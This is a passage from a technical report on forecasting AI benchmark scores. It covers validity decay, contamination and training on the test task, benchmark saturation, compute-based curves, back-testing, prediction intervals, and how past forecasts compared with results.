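Psychologists have two main explanations for validity decay. One is that people change, for instance because some learn faster than others, so their old scores go out of date. The other is that the task starts to demand different abilities. A new typist has to think about where the keys are, while an experienced one mainly needs fast fingers. An employer should retest people if they have changed, but needs a different test if the demands have changed, because a new score on the same test won't help much.

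Hulin and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment by Dunham in which people practised a tracking task. Ability tests taken after practice predicted final performance better than tests taken before it, which suggests that people's abilities had changed. But the later tests predicted final performance less well than the early tests had predicted early performance, so out-of-date scores explained only part of the decay in predictive accuracy.

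A second score can also predict better because it contains less error. When military recruits retook the US armed forces' aptitude tests, their second scores had higher validity than their first. Peterson and colleagues found no decisive evidence on whether this was because the recruits had changed or because the second test had measured them better, but they doubted it was because the recruits had changed.

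Phillip Ackerman's theory of skill acquisition, from the late 1980s, predicts when a task's demands will change. People first have to understand a new task, which depends on general ability. With practice they develop a routine, and quick perception becomes more important. Eventually they act almost automatically, and their performance depends mostly on the speed and accuracy of their movements. This progression happens only if the same situation always requires the same response. In work that keeps presenting new problems, general ability should keep predicting performance.

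In *The Stability of Validity Coefficients Over Time*, Farrell and McDaniel (2001) tested the theory on workers in real jobs, using data from a large US aptitude-testing programme. They found that the way validity changed with experience depended on whether the work could become routine. But they compared workers with different amounts of experience rather than following the same people, so some of the differences may reflect who stayed in the job.

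The best evidence on the two explanations comes from Dahlke, Kostal and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Abilities vs. Changing Tasks*. They had up to four consecutive years of test scores for the same high school students, and their grades from all four years of college. They isolated the effect of the scores' age by predicting one year's college grades from older and newer scores, and the effect of changing demands by predicting different years' grades from the same scores. Changing demands had a much stronger effect than the age of the scores, which made only a modest difference.

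### What changes when a model's weights stay the same

A released model's weights, the numbers that training produces, don't change. If an evaluator runs the same weights with the same software two years later, the score will be the same apart from chance. Retesting an old model can correct a mistake or reduce random error, but it can't reveal anything the model has learned since the first test, because the model hasn't learned anything. The effect of old scores, which was modest among students, should therefore be close to zero for models.

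A relation fitted across models can go out of date if developers train later models differently. For example, developers have begun to raise mathematics scores through reinforcement learning, so a high score is probably weaker evidence of a model's general knowledge than it was in 2023.

The tasks people give models also change. For example, Epoch AI dropped the easy chart-making task from its office tests. A forecaster who predicts "success at office work" from a relation fitted to the old tasks would then tend to overestimate the score.

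A fixed set of tasks can measure different things in weak and strong models. A weak model usually fails a programming task because it can't write working code. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI analysis of SWE-bench Verified, which found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. Scores also increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the software projects in training. Among the strongest models, the benchmark may therefore have become partly a test of familiarity with those projects.

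### Training for the test

Training data is contaminated when it includes a test's questions or answers. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied a more common practice, which they call training on the test task and don't consider cheating. For example, developers who expect customers to look at MMLU scores can train a model on other multiple-choice exam questions without using any from MMLU.

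One study found that newer models did better than older ones with the same pre-training compute on both MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers gave all the models similar preparation by training them on the same relevant examples before testing, most of the newer models' advantage disappeared. Much of what looked like better use of compute was therefore probably preparation for these kinds of test.

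When developers train models for a particular test, the effect on a forecast depends on which test they choose. Suppose models that score ten points higher on a benchmark usually score six points higher on office work. If developers train for the benchmark and raise its scores by ten points without improving office work, the forecast for office work will be six points too high. If they train for the office tasks instead, the forecast will be too low.

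One way to look for contamination is to compare scores on a test from before the models' release with scores on one that only the later models could have seen. Zhang, Jin and colleagues did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* with two sets of competition mathematics problems. All the models in their comparison came out after the older set, MATH-500, but only some came out after 6 February 2025, the date of the newer set, AIME 2025.

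They converted both scores to log-odds and fitted a line from MATH-500 to AIME 2025. They then checked whether the later models did better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores implied. Among 90 models, the later ones did, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = .15). They found no clear contamination, but could have missed a modest amount. They also couldn't have detected training for competition mathematics in general, because it would raise both scores.

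A single model can score far higher than others like it. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the next best versions scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate why, but the model has "Benchmaxx" in its name, and it seems likely that it was trained on the benchmarks. A few models like this could badly distort a fit based on record scores.

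### Whether benchmarks wear out with age

Akhtar and colleagues studied how well 60 text benchmarks still separated the leading models. For each benchmark they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is near 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart, and near 0 when the gap between them is clear. It was at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. A high index doesn't necessarily mean that a benchmark is saturated in the usual sense, because five models that all scored 30% would also produce one.

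A benchmark's age was a poor guide to whether it still worked. The share with a high index was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, calls the trend suggestive and warns against treating it as a law. But when Akhtar and colleagues analysed many features of the benchmarks together, age had one of the most consistent effects. A forecaster who discarded every benchmark after five years would still lose many useful ones and keep many newer ones that no longer separate the leading models.

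The finding that about half of the tests are saturated also depends on an unusual assumption. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, the researchers calculated the standard error for a test with n questions as if it had only √n. If the top five models score between 88% and 92% on a test with 1,000 questions, treating it as a test with 32 questions gives a high index of about .75. Using all 1,000 gives a very low index of about .0001.

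When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of .92. Their index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one has expired.

Akhtar and colleagues also found less saturation in larger tests, partly because the formula gives larger tests a smaller standard error. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to conclude that privacy doesn't help.

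### A compute curve tested on later models

Zhang and colleagues also tested directly whether curves fitted to one period's models still worked in the next. They used thousands of open models from a public leaderboard, each with scores on six benchmarks. Most were post-trained versions of a much smaller number of base models. For each benchmark, the researchers estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute would not exceed:

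score = y₀ + L/(1 + e^(−(a + b log₁₀ C)))

C is the compute used to pre-train the base model, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, and y₀ + L is the highest. The constants a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. To keep the curve near the top of the data, the fitting method penalises a model's distance above the curve 49 times as heavily as the same distance below it.

The curve is meant to show what a developer could achieve with a given amount of compute and good current post-training. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, it gives 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest level of MATH, and 42% on GPQA. The researchers didn't fit a curve to the highest scores, because those depend on how many models people have made and on outliers like the "Benchmaxx" model.

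One study divided its models into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the others were the three quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. The study fitted a curve to each of the first three periods, intending 98% of models to fall below it, and then checked what share of the next period's models did. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MuSR, the share was within two percentage points of 98%.

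A two-point error is larger than it sounds, because if 96% of new models are below the curve, 4% are above it, twice the intended 2%. The error can't exceed two points in the other direction, because at most 100% of models can be below the curve. A flat line at a score of 100% would therefore pass this test despite being useless.

The researchers also scored the curves on later models with the same lopsided penalty they had used to fit them, which does count against a curve that is too high. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the penalty for the S-shaped curve was 21% lower than for a flat line that ignored compute. Using compute therefore improved the predictions, but much of the remaining error came from differences between models with the same compute.

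The curves were less reliable for IFEval and especially for the hardest MATH problems, where too many later models exceeded the first period's curve. Post-training also adds most on these two benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, base models already scored close to the curve. A relation with pre-training compute probably lasts longest when post-training contributes little, because new post-training methods are then unlikely to change it much.

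For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the 98th-percentile score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. The MMLU-Pro curve, which predicts scores from compute, could still stay stable because later models of the same size probably used more compute by training on more text. A forecaster who predicted scores from size would have found a much less stable relation.

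The researchers then tested about 2,000 more open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. On most benchmarks, the old curves were still above the best scores. The main exceptions were again on MATH, where the upper limit rose mostly among models with a lot of compute, so raising the old curve by the same number of points everywhere wouldn't have corrected it.

This is good evidence that some relations can last for months, but the conditions were favourable. The tests between periods looked only about three months ahead and covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had used. Many of the new models also shared a base model with earlier ones. Llama 3 8B was the base for 167 models in the first period and 197 in the last. A curve that works for new versions of a familiar base model may still fail for a new base model with ten times the compute.

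Results from an older version of the leaderboard were much less stable. Scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA jumped between the first and second periods. By the third, all six benchmarks were saturated, and extra compute made little or no difference except on MMLU.

### When the level shifts and when the ranking decays

Forecasts can fail because every model scores higher than expected or because the models that score well aren't the ones expected to. In this example, a forecaster predicts five models' scores, and the last two columns give two possible outcomes.

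| Model | Predicted | If the level shifts | If the ranking decays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 45% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 55% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 65% | 70% |
| D | 60% | 75% | 40% |
| E | 70% | 85% | 60% |

The average error is about the same in both cases, at 15 points if the level shifts and 16 if the ranking decays. After a shift in level, predicted and actual scores still have a correlation of 1, and adding 15 points to every prediction corrects the error. When the ranking decays, the correlation falls to .3, and adding a constant would not help because the average prediction already equals the average actual score.

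The shift in level would hardly affect a firm choosing between models, because E is still the best. But a government whose plans assumed that no model would reach 80% until next year would find that one already had.

The hiring studies measure decay with correlations, so they provide evidence about rankings but almost none about shifts in level. Zhang and colleagues' curves instead show how high scores can go with a given amount of compute, and the checks on later models don't show whether the curves rank individual models correctly. A forecaster therefore can't treat the average fall of .15 in validity as an estimate of how fast a predicted score will become inaccurate.

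A weaker correlation doesn't always make a test less useful either. Hulin and colleagues discuss a third explanation for validity decay, in which workers compare themselves with their colleagues, and those who are behind try harder while those who are ahead relax. The test's correlation with performance among the staff then falls, but the group as a whole may still do better than people hired without it.

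### Signs that a fit has expired

The clearest sign that a fitted relation is failing is a run of errors in the same direction. If the fit is still good, a new model should be about as likely to score above its prediction as below it. Six new models from six unrelated developers would then all fall on the same side of their predictions only about 3% of the time. The same result from six versions of one model would be much weaker evidence.

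A forecaster can check a 98th-percentile curve by counting how many new models score above it. If the curve still holds, one model in 50 should do so on average. Four or more in 50 would do so only about 2% of the time if the models were independent.

Results on a fresh test can help explain forecast errors. If new models do unexpectedly well on an old public benchmark but not on recently written questions about the same subject, developers have probably trained for the old benchmark. If the models do unexpectedly well on both, they have probably improved, and the forecaster needs to update the relation. Progress at the frontier has been faster since 2024, for example, so errors from an older trend line would not necessarily mean that the benchmarks were contaminated.

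A predictor may also have stopped being useful if the leading models' scores on it differ by no more than chance would produce. On a test with 200 independent questions, two models that score about 95% need to be more than four points apart before the difference is clear.

Some signs that a fitted relation may stop holding appear before any new scores. A developer may announce a new training method, as OpenAI did with o1, or an evaluator may replace the easiest tasks or change the software that runs the test. When the test changes, the forecaster should run a few old models on the new version. If their scores change, the forecaster needs to adjust the old relation before applying it to the new version.

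Refitting doesn't require testing every new model. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to choose models that span the range of compute and are especially informative about the curve's shape. They got nearly the same curves at about 20% of the cost of testing every model, and 5% was enough for GPQA and MuSR. These savings apply to open models with known compute, which are far more numerous than frontier models.

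With only a few new frontier models, a forecaster may have to keep the old slope and re-estimate only the level. Suppose six new models score an average of 12 points above their predictions, and the usual scatter of individual models around the line is nine points. The standard error of that average is about 3.7 points, so the level has almost certainly shifted. Adding 12 points to the line is a reasonable correction if the gap is similar for weak and strong models. If the gap is much larger for the strongest models, the slope has probably changed too, and six models are too few to estimate a new one well.

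## Testing the method on past data and setting an interval

Forecasters usually test a refitted relation with a back-test, which avoids waiting a year for new scores. They pick a past date, fit the method to the data available then, and compare its predictions with later scores.

### Running a back-test

The forecaster should begin by writing down which models count, which predictors and curve to use, how far ahead to predict, and how to measure the error. If someone tries 20 versions of a method on the same past data and reports the best one, its accuracy is partly luck. Ruan and colleagues avoided this in their later test by publishing their formulas before the new models appeared.

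The rule must also specify which scores count. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, an interim review of a forecasting survey, excluded o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because it was the best of five attempts. Without it, the best score at the end of 2024 was 62%. A forecast of no progress during 2025 would then have been 19 points too low instead of nine, making any real method look better by comparison.

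A forecaster should split past data by date, rather than at random as many machine-learning studies do. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 5% in January, 12% in July and 27% the following January. A random split might hold out the July score. Estimating it as the midpoint of the other two gives 16%, which is only four points off. A split by date holds out the latest score, and extending the rise from 5% to 12% gives 19%, which is eight points off. Random splits make a method look too good because filling a gap is easier than forecasting.

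A back-test should date each score by when it became available, which may be months after the model's release. Refitting an index can also change the scores of older models, so a 2025 model's current score on the Epoch Capabilities Index partly reflects data from 2026. A fair back-test would refit the index using only scores published before the cut-off.

Each model family should be entirely in the fitting data or entirely in the test data. If a developer's small model is in the fitting data and a larger model from the same family is in the test data, the method can do well just by picking up that developer's peculiarities. If the goal is to forecast the next model from a familiar developer, earlier models from that developer can stay in the fitting data, but the forecaster should report errors separately for familiar and new families.

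Every calculation used to make the forecast must use only data from before the cut-off, including rescaling, filling in missing scores and extracting principal components. Pimpale and colleagues computed their principal components from the earlier models alone. They also left out the benchmark they were predicting, because otherwise they would have predicted its score partly from itself.

The next step is to compare the method with three simple forecasts: that the score won't change, that it will follow a straight line through past scores, and that it will rise by as much as it did last year. An average error of five points in forecasts made a year ahead is impressive if scores rise by 30 points a year, but useless if they rise by four, because assuming no change would be more accurate.

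A method can do well from one cut-off date by luck, so the forecaster should repeat the test from several dates, adding the newly available models to the fit each time. Each test should cover the same length of time as the real forecast. Tests that cover overlapping periods provide less evidence than the same number of separate tests, because their errors can share a cause. For example, if a surprisingly good model comes out in the autumn, year-ahead forecasts made in January, February and March of that year will all be too low.

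### Why a good fit gets worse on new models

Regression weights fit the accidents of a sample as well as the real relation, and the accidents don't recur. Personnel researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy shrinkage. They learned to calculate weights on one group of employees and check them on another. The adjusted R² estimates how much of the variance the predictors would explain if the sample were very large:

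adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

Here n is the number of models and p is the number of predictors. With 20 models, seven predictors and an R² of .80, the result is 1 − .20 × 19/12, or about .68.

Even .68 is too optimistic for new models, because the forecaster has to use weights estimated from the 20 models rather than the ideal weights. Stein's formula, another standard correction, multiplies the unexplained share by two further factors, (n − 2)/(n − p − 2) and (n + 1)/n, which lowers the estimate to about .46.

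| Models | Predictors | R² in the fit | Adjusted R² | Expected on new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | .80 | .68 | .46 |
| 20 | 2 | .80 | .78 | .74 |
| 200 | 7 | .80 | .79 | .78 |

On average, seven columns of random numbers would "explain" about 37% of the variance among 20 models. The formulas also assume that the forecaster chose the seven predictors in advance. If the forecaster instead picked the best seven of 40 benchmarks, the true shrinkage would be larger. Both formulas apply to new models of the same kind as the old ones, so they don't account for changes in how developers train models.

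### How many models a scaling law needs

Developers who train their own series of small models face the same problem when they predict loss. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected the training records of 485 models from more than 40 families. They fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, using smaller models to predict the loss of the largest model in each family.

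Choshen and colleagues used as a baseline the assumption that the large model would be no better than the best small one, which was wrong by 18% on average. The best scaling laws usually had errors of about 4%. They think it unreasonable to expect much better, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can differ in loss by up to 3.5%. Larger errors can still be tolerable if a developer is choosing between options that differ by 10% or 20%.

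They recommend fitting at least five models, and often prefer adding several small models to adding one large one. A single model whose results are off by chance can spoil a fit. In the Pythia family, one group of models made the forecasts worse even when the fit also included larger models.

Models that make a forecast worse are hard to identify in advance. The researchers left out one model size at a time and predicted it from the others. They expected the model that was hardest to predict to be the one harming the forecast. In 58% of cases, however, removing that model gave a worse forecast of the real target than removing any other. Deleting the point furthest from the curve may therefore remove the most useful one.

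Repeating each training run would average out some of the random variation between runs. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), on insurance pricing models, reports results from training every model five times. Choshen and colleagues consider repetition wasteful for language models and would train models of other sizes instead, which also reveals more about the curve.

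Copies of a model saved partway through training also provide data, and using them takes less compute than training more models. Including them improved the forecasts considerably, except for copies from the first 10 billion tokens, when loss is erratic. Leaving out those early copies cut the error for some model families from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. But the same chance factors affect every copy from a run, so 100 copies from one run shouldn't count as 100 models when the forecaster calculates an interval.

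A developer with only one small model can estimate the effect of size from another model family. For OLMo, this method used copies of a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%. It was much less accurate for Meta's OPT family, where predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37% when made from an 8.7-billion-parameter model and by 15% when made from a 30-billion-parameter one.

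### Percentage points or log-odds

The choice of scale can matter more than any of this. In the example with scores of 5%, 12% and 27%, the score rose by 22 points in a year. Another 22 points would bring it to 49% the next year. In log-odds, the three scores are −2.94, −1.99 and −0.99, a rise of 1.95. Another 1.95 would bring it to 0.96, or about 72%.

| | Extended in points | Extended in log-odds |
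|---|---|---|
| Half a year before the first score | −6% | 2% |
| One year after the last score | 49% | 72% |
| Two years after | 71% | 95% |
| Four years after | 115% | 99.9% |

Log-odds seem better here because they rose by almost the same amount in each half-year (0.95 and 1.00), while the gains in percentage points were 7 and 15. They also can't produce scores below 0% or above 100%. But three scores are very little evidence for the shape of a curve.

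The better scale depends partly on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a steadily improving model will fail nearly all of them at first, then pass them in quick succession, so its score will follow an S-shaped curve and the log-odds will rise in a straight line. If the tasks are spread evenly from very easy to very hard, each step of progress adds about the same number of solved tasks, so percentage points work better. Percentage points are also reasonable for short forecasts between about 30% and 70%, where the S-shaped curve is nearly straight.

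The online summary *SWE-bench* provides real data for comparing the scales. It lists scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview on four versions of the benchmark. Among these, Pro has harder problems, Multilingual covers nine programming languages, and Multimodal includes screenshots.

| Version | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 77.8% | 87.3% | 9.5 | 0.67 |
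| Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 | 1.30 |
| Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 | 1.12 |
| Multimodal | 27.1% | 59.0% | 31.9 | 1.35 |

On three of the four versions, the gains in log-odds were similar although the gains in points ranged from 13 to 32. Mythos Preview gained far fewer points on Verified than on Pro because its Verified score had less room to rise. The fourth version, Multilingual, doesn't fit this pattern, so a gain in log-odds on one test doesn't reliably predict the gain on another.

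### Near the floor and the ceiling

Log-odds magnify small errors in very low scores. If the 5% in the example came from a test with 100 tasks, luck could easily have moved it by two points. Starting from 3% instead would raise the log-odds forecast from 72% to 82%, and starting from 7% would lower it to 65%. The forecast in percentage points would move only to 51% or 47%. A score of zero has no log-odds. Zero out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

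Models often score near zero on new benchmarks because designers want the benchmarks to stay useful as models improve. Some designers discard every question that a particular model answers correctly, which guarantees that model a score of zero. It would probably get a few of the remaining questions right on another try, so part of the next model's apparent progress comes from chance rather than greater ability.

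A score near zero also gives forecasters no trend to extend. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 2% until o3 raised it to 24%. By the end of 2025 it was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. In log-odds, the jump to o3 was 2.7 and the gain over the following year was only 0.8, so a forecaster who extended the jump would have predicted far too high a score. Easier tasks of the same kind, or partial credit, can provide a usable trend before the main score starts to rise.

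Faulty tasks may keep scores below 100%. If 10% of the tasks in the example were impossible, the forecaster should divide each score by 0.9 before taking log-odds, then multiply the forecast by 0.9. With this correction, the year-ahead forecast falls only from 72% to 68%, but the two-year forecast falls from 95% to 86%.

The ceiling is hard to estimate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. Experienced programmers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). If all 82 were impossible, the ceiling would be about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so a ceiling in that region looked plausible. Epoch AI noted that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had run, and cited error rates of 5% to 10%.

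Mythos Preview then scored 93.9%. Evidently some of the faulty problems could be solved, and familiarity with the software may help. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 passing a test that required an option the problem never mentioned, after recalling that a later version of the software had it. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark for reasons like this. A forecaster who had set the ceiling at 84% or 87% would have ruled out a score that a model reached within two months.

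The uncertainty also affects anything calculated from such scores. In a comment on *Claude Mythos system card preview*, an analyst converted the rise from 80.8% to 93.9% into an increase in the 50% time horizon from 6 to 34 hours. The analyst had never published the method because, unless the ceiling is known, the result could be almost anything.

### A forecast that has come due

Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts are a good test of these ideas because most of the dates they predicted have passed. They compared six methods. Two predicted a benchmark score directly from release date or training compute, using an S-shaped curve. For the other four, they used a straight line to predict an intermediate measure from date or compute, then an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from that measure. The intermediate measure was either a model's Chatbot Arena rating or the first principal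 component of its other benchmark scores.

They back-tested the methods on 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, moving the cut-off date forward and refitting each time. Predicting a model's rating from its release date, and then its benchmark score from that rating, had about half the error of starting from compute. They chose this method for their main forecasts, partly for its accuracy and partly because release dates and ratings are public.

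The back-test was easier than the real task in two ways. Some of its test periods were only two months long, while the main forecasts extended almost a year ahead. The six benchmarks were also mostly question sets, whereas the forecasts concerned agents that use tools over many steps.

For the agents, they made separate forecasts for simple tools and for the best publicly reported systems. The third benchmark, RE-Bench, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert gets 1.

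| Benchmark | Tools | Forecast for January 2026 | Score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Best reported | 87% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Simple | 54% | about 73% |
| Cybench | Best reported | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | Simple | 0.73 | 1.04 to 1.13 |

Another forecast, 55% for Cybench with simple tools, has no closely matching result. Both RE-Bench figures are for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI gives 1.13, based on five of the seven problems, while Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives 1.04. The same document reports 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. Google DeepMind probably put more effort into getting good results in its tests than the forecast assumed, which would explain part of the gap.

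The forecasts still beat an assumption of no progress. The Cybench score had been 35%, so that assumption would have been 47 points too low, while the forecast was 16 points too low. On RE-Bench, where the best score had been 0.61, the forecast reduced the error by about a quarter.

The most informative error is in the second row. Pimpale and colleagues expected better tools to add 33 points to scores on SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 3 Pro scored 73% in Epoch AI's tests and 76.2% in the comparison table that Anthropic (2026) published with Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of 3.2 points. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's tools may have been better than the simple ones in the forecast. Still, the gain from better tools seems to have shrunk a lot, probably because developers now train models to do what the surrounding software used to do.

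They also predicted when each benchmark would reach a milestone, with a 95% interval.

| Milestone | Forecast | 95% interval | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | February 2026 |
| 1.0 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | November 2025 |

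The April date is the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. The Cybench milestone came before its interval began. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 93% per attempt, up from 79% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic ran only 37 of the 40 tasks, and the score would be 86% if the model had failed the other three. But Anthropic left those out because of technical problems and lack of time, so the model would probably have passed 90% on the full set.

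One miss in three is not strong evidence against the intervals, since it would happen at least 14% of the time even if all three were well calibrated. The RE-Bench interval was also almost eight years wide, so it was very unlikely to miss.

### Why intervals from the fit are too narrow

Pimpale and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping. They drew models at random from their data, allowing repeats, and refitted the curves. They did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting dates formed the interval. This measures how much the forecast depends on which models happen to be in the data, but it leaves out other sources of error.

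The simplest mistake in setting an interval is to leave out the scatter of individual models around the line. In the earlier example of 60 models with a typical error of 9 points, the standard error of the line near the middle of the data is about 1.2 points. An interval of two standard errors either way, or about 2.4 points, describes the average of many similar models, but a single new model could be 18 points from the line.

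Even the line is less certain than it looks, because some of the models are related. Suppose the 60 models belong to 12 families of five, and errors within a family have a correlation of .6. The 60 models then provide about as much information as 18 unrelated ones, and the true standard error is 1.8 times the calculated one. A bootstrap that draws whole families instead of single models would account for this.

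Resampling also fits the same kind of curve every time, so it misses the uncertainty about which curve to use. In the three-score example, repeated fits in percentage points would cluster around 49%, and those in log-odds around 72%. If the back-test can't show which scale is better, the interval should cover both clusters.

New training methods are the hardest to allow for, because a back-test reflects them only if one was introduced during the test period. A cut-off before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first o1 model, is therefore useful for checking how far off the method's forecasts would have been for the models that followed. The next new training method could have a larger or smaller effect, so how much to widen the interval for it is a matter of judgement.

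### Building an interval from past errors

Back-test errors already reflect scatter, bad curves and any surprises in the period, so they are a better basis for an interval. Few benchmarks last long enough for many separate year-ahead tests, so forecasters usually have to pool errors from several benchmarks. Suppose the new forecast is 60%, and past forecasts for eight benchmarks missed by −12, −7, −4, −1, 3, 5, 9 and 14 points, where a positive number means that the actual score was higher than forecast.

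The simplest interval spans the range of the eight past errors, from 12 points below the forecast to 14 above it, or 48% to 74%. If the next error is equally likely to take any of the nine places when ranked with those eight, it has a 7/9 chance, or 78%, of falling within their range. Getting a 95% interval this way would take at least 39 past errors.

With only eight errors, the forecaster has to assume a shape for their distribution. Their typical size (the square root of the average squared error) is 8.1 points. If they follow a bell curve centred on zero, the 95% interval extends about 2.3 times that far on either side of the forecast, from 41% to 79%. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small because eight errors give only a rough estimate of the spread. The true interval is probably even wider, since a year of unusually fast progress would raise scores on all eight benchmarks together.

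Near the limits of the scale, errors should be measured in log-odds. An interval of 19 points either side of a 90% forecast would have an upper limit of 109%. If the typical error is 0.45 in log-odds, the same method gives an interval from 76% to 96%.

Errors from short tests must be scaled up before they apply to a longer forecast. Suppose the typical error two months ahead is 4 points. If the errors in each two-month period are independent, the typical error grows with the square root of time and reaches about 9 points after 11 months. If the trend itself has the wrong slope, the error grows in proportion to time and reaches 22 points. Only back-testing over longer periods can show which case is closer.

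### Checking coverage

The forecaster should calculate each interval from errors known before its cut-off date, because intervals will nearly always cover the errors used to build them. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, should then be about 80% for 80% intervals.

Ten forecasts provide only a weak check. If the 80% intervals are right, five or fewer of the ten outcomes will fall inside them only about 3% of the time, so a result that bad is a clear warning. Exactly six will fall inside about 9% of the time, so that result proves little. The direction of the misses also matters. Four outcomes above their intervals and none below suggest that the forecasts are too low, which widening the intervals on both sides would not correct.

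Coverage alone would favour a forecaster who always gave an interval from 0 to 100%. A standard remedy is to score each interval by its width plus a penalty for misses, with lower scores being better. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end. If the outcome is 60%, an interval from 48% to 74% scores 26 and one from 40% to 85% scores 45. If the outcome is 82%, the narrow interval scores 26 + 10 × 8 = 106, and the wide one still scores 45.

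## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Since at least 2021, people have published forecasts of AI benchmark scores for specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with the results. The forecasts came from professional forecasters, expert panels, AI company leaders and people who simply extended a trend. Some overestimated the pace of progress, but the largest errors were underestimates.

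### Mathematics and exam scores, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley offered prizes for forecasting the best score on each of four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results.

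| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters didn't expect it to pass 50% until 2025, but it did so three years earlier. The MATH and MMLU results were both far into the tails of the forecasters' distributions.

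Google's Minerva model raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been nearly six points too high. When one model brings most of a year's progress, a small error in timing can look like a large error in the score.

The forecasters may also have been unable to express all their uncertainty, because Hypermind's software limited how widely they could spread their probabilities. Steinhardt therefore points to a forecast he had bought from another group, Samotsvety, which had no such limit. Samotsvety gave about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026, so it also thought that score unlikely by 2022. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's introduction.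 A forecaster who had collected such cases could have allowed for a jump on MATH without foreseeing Minerva.

The second year went better. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters' MMLU predictions were again far too low. Their median in the summer of 2022 was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt estimated would result from combining two already published methods.

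Steinhardt had also written down which improvements he expected, and most of them happened, though he forgot that developers would also train larger models on more text. Being mostly right about the improvements makes his success on MATH more convincing than the score alone would, since a forecaster can get one number right through errors that cancel.

A larger contest in 2022 had 169 participants, including experts in their fields and superforecasters, who had the best records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored their forecasts on 38 questions. The superforecasters had given four AI outcomes that later occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given them 24.6%. One of these outcomes was AI reaching gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters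 gave a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

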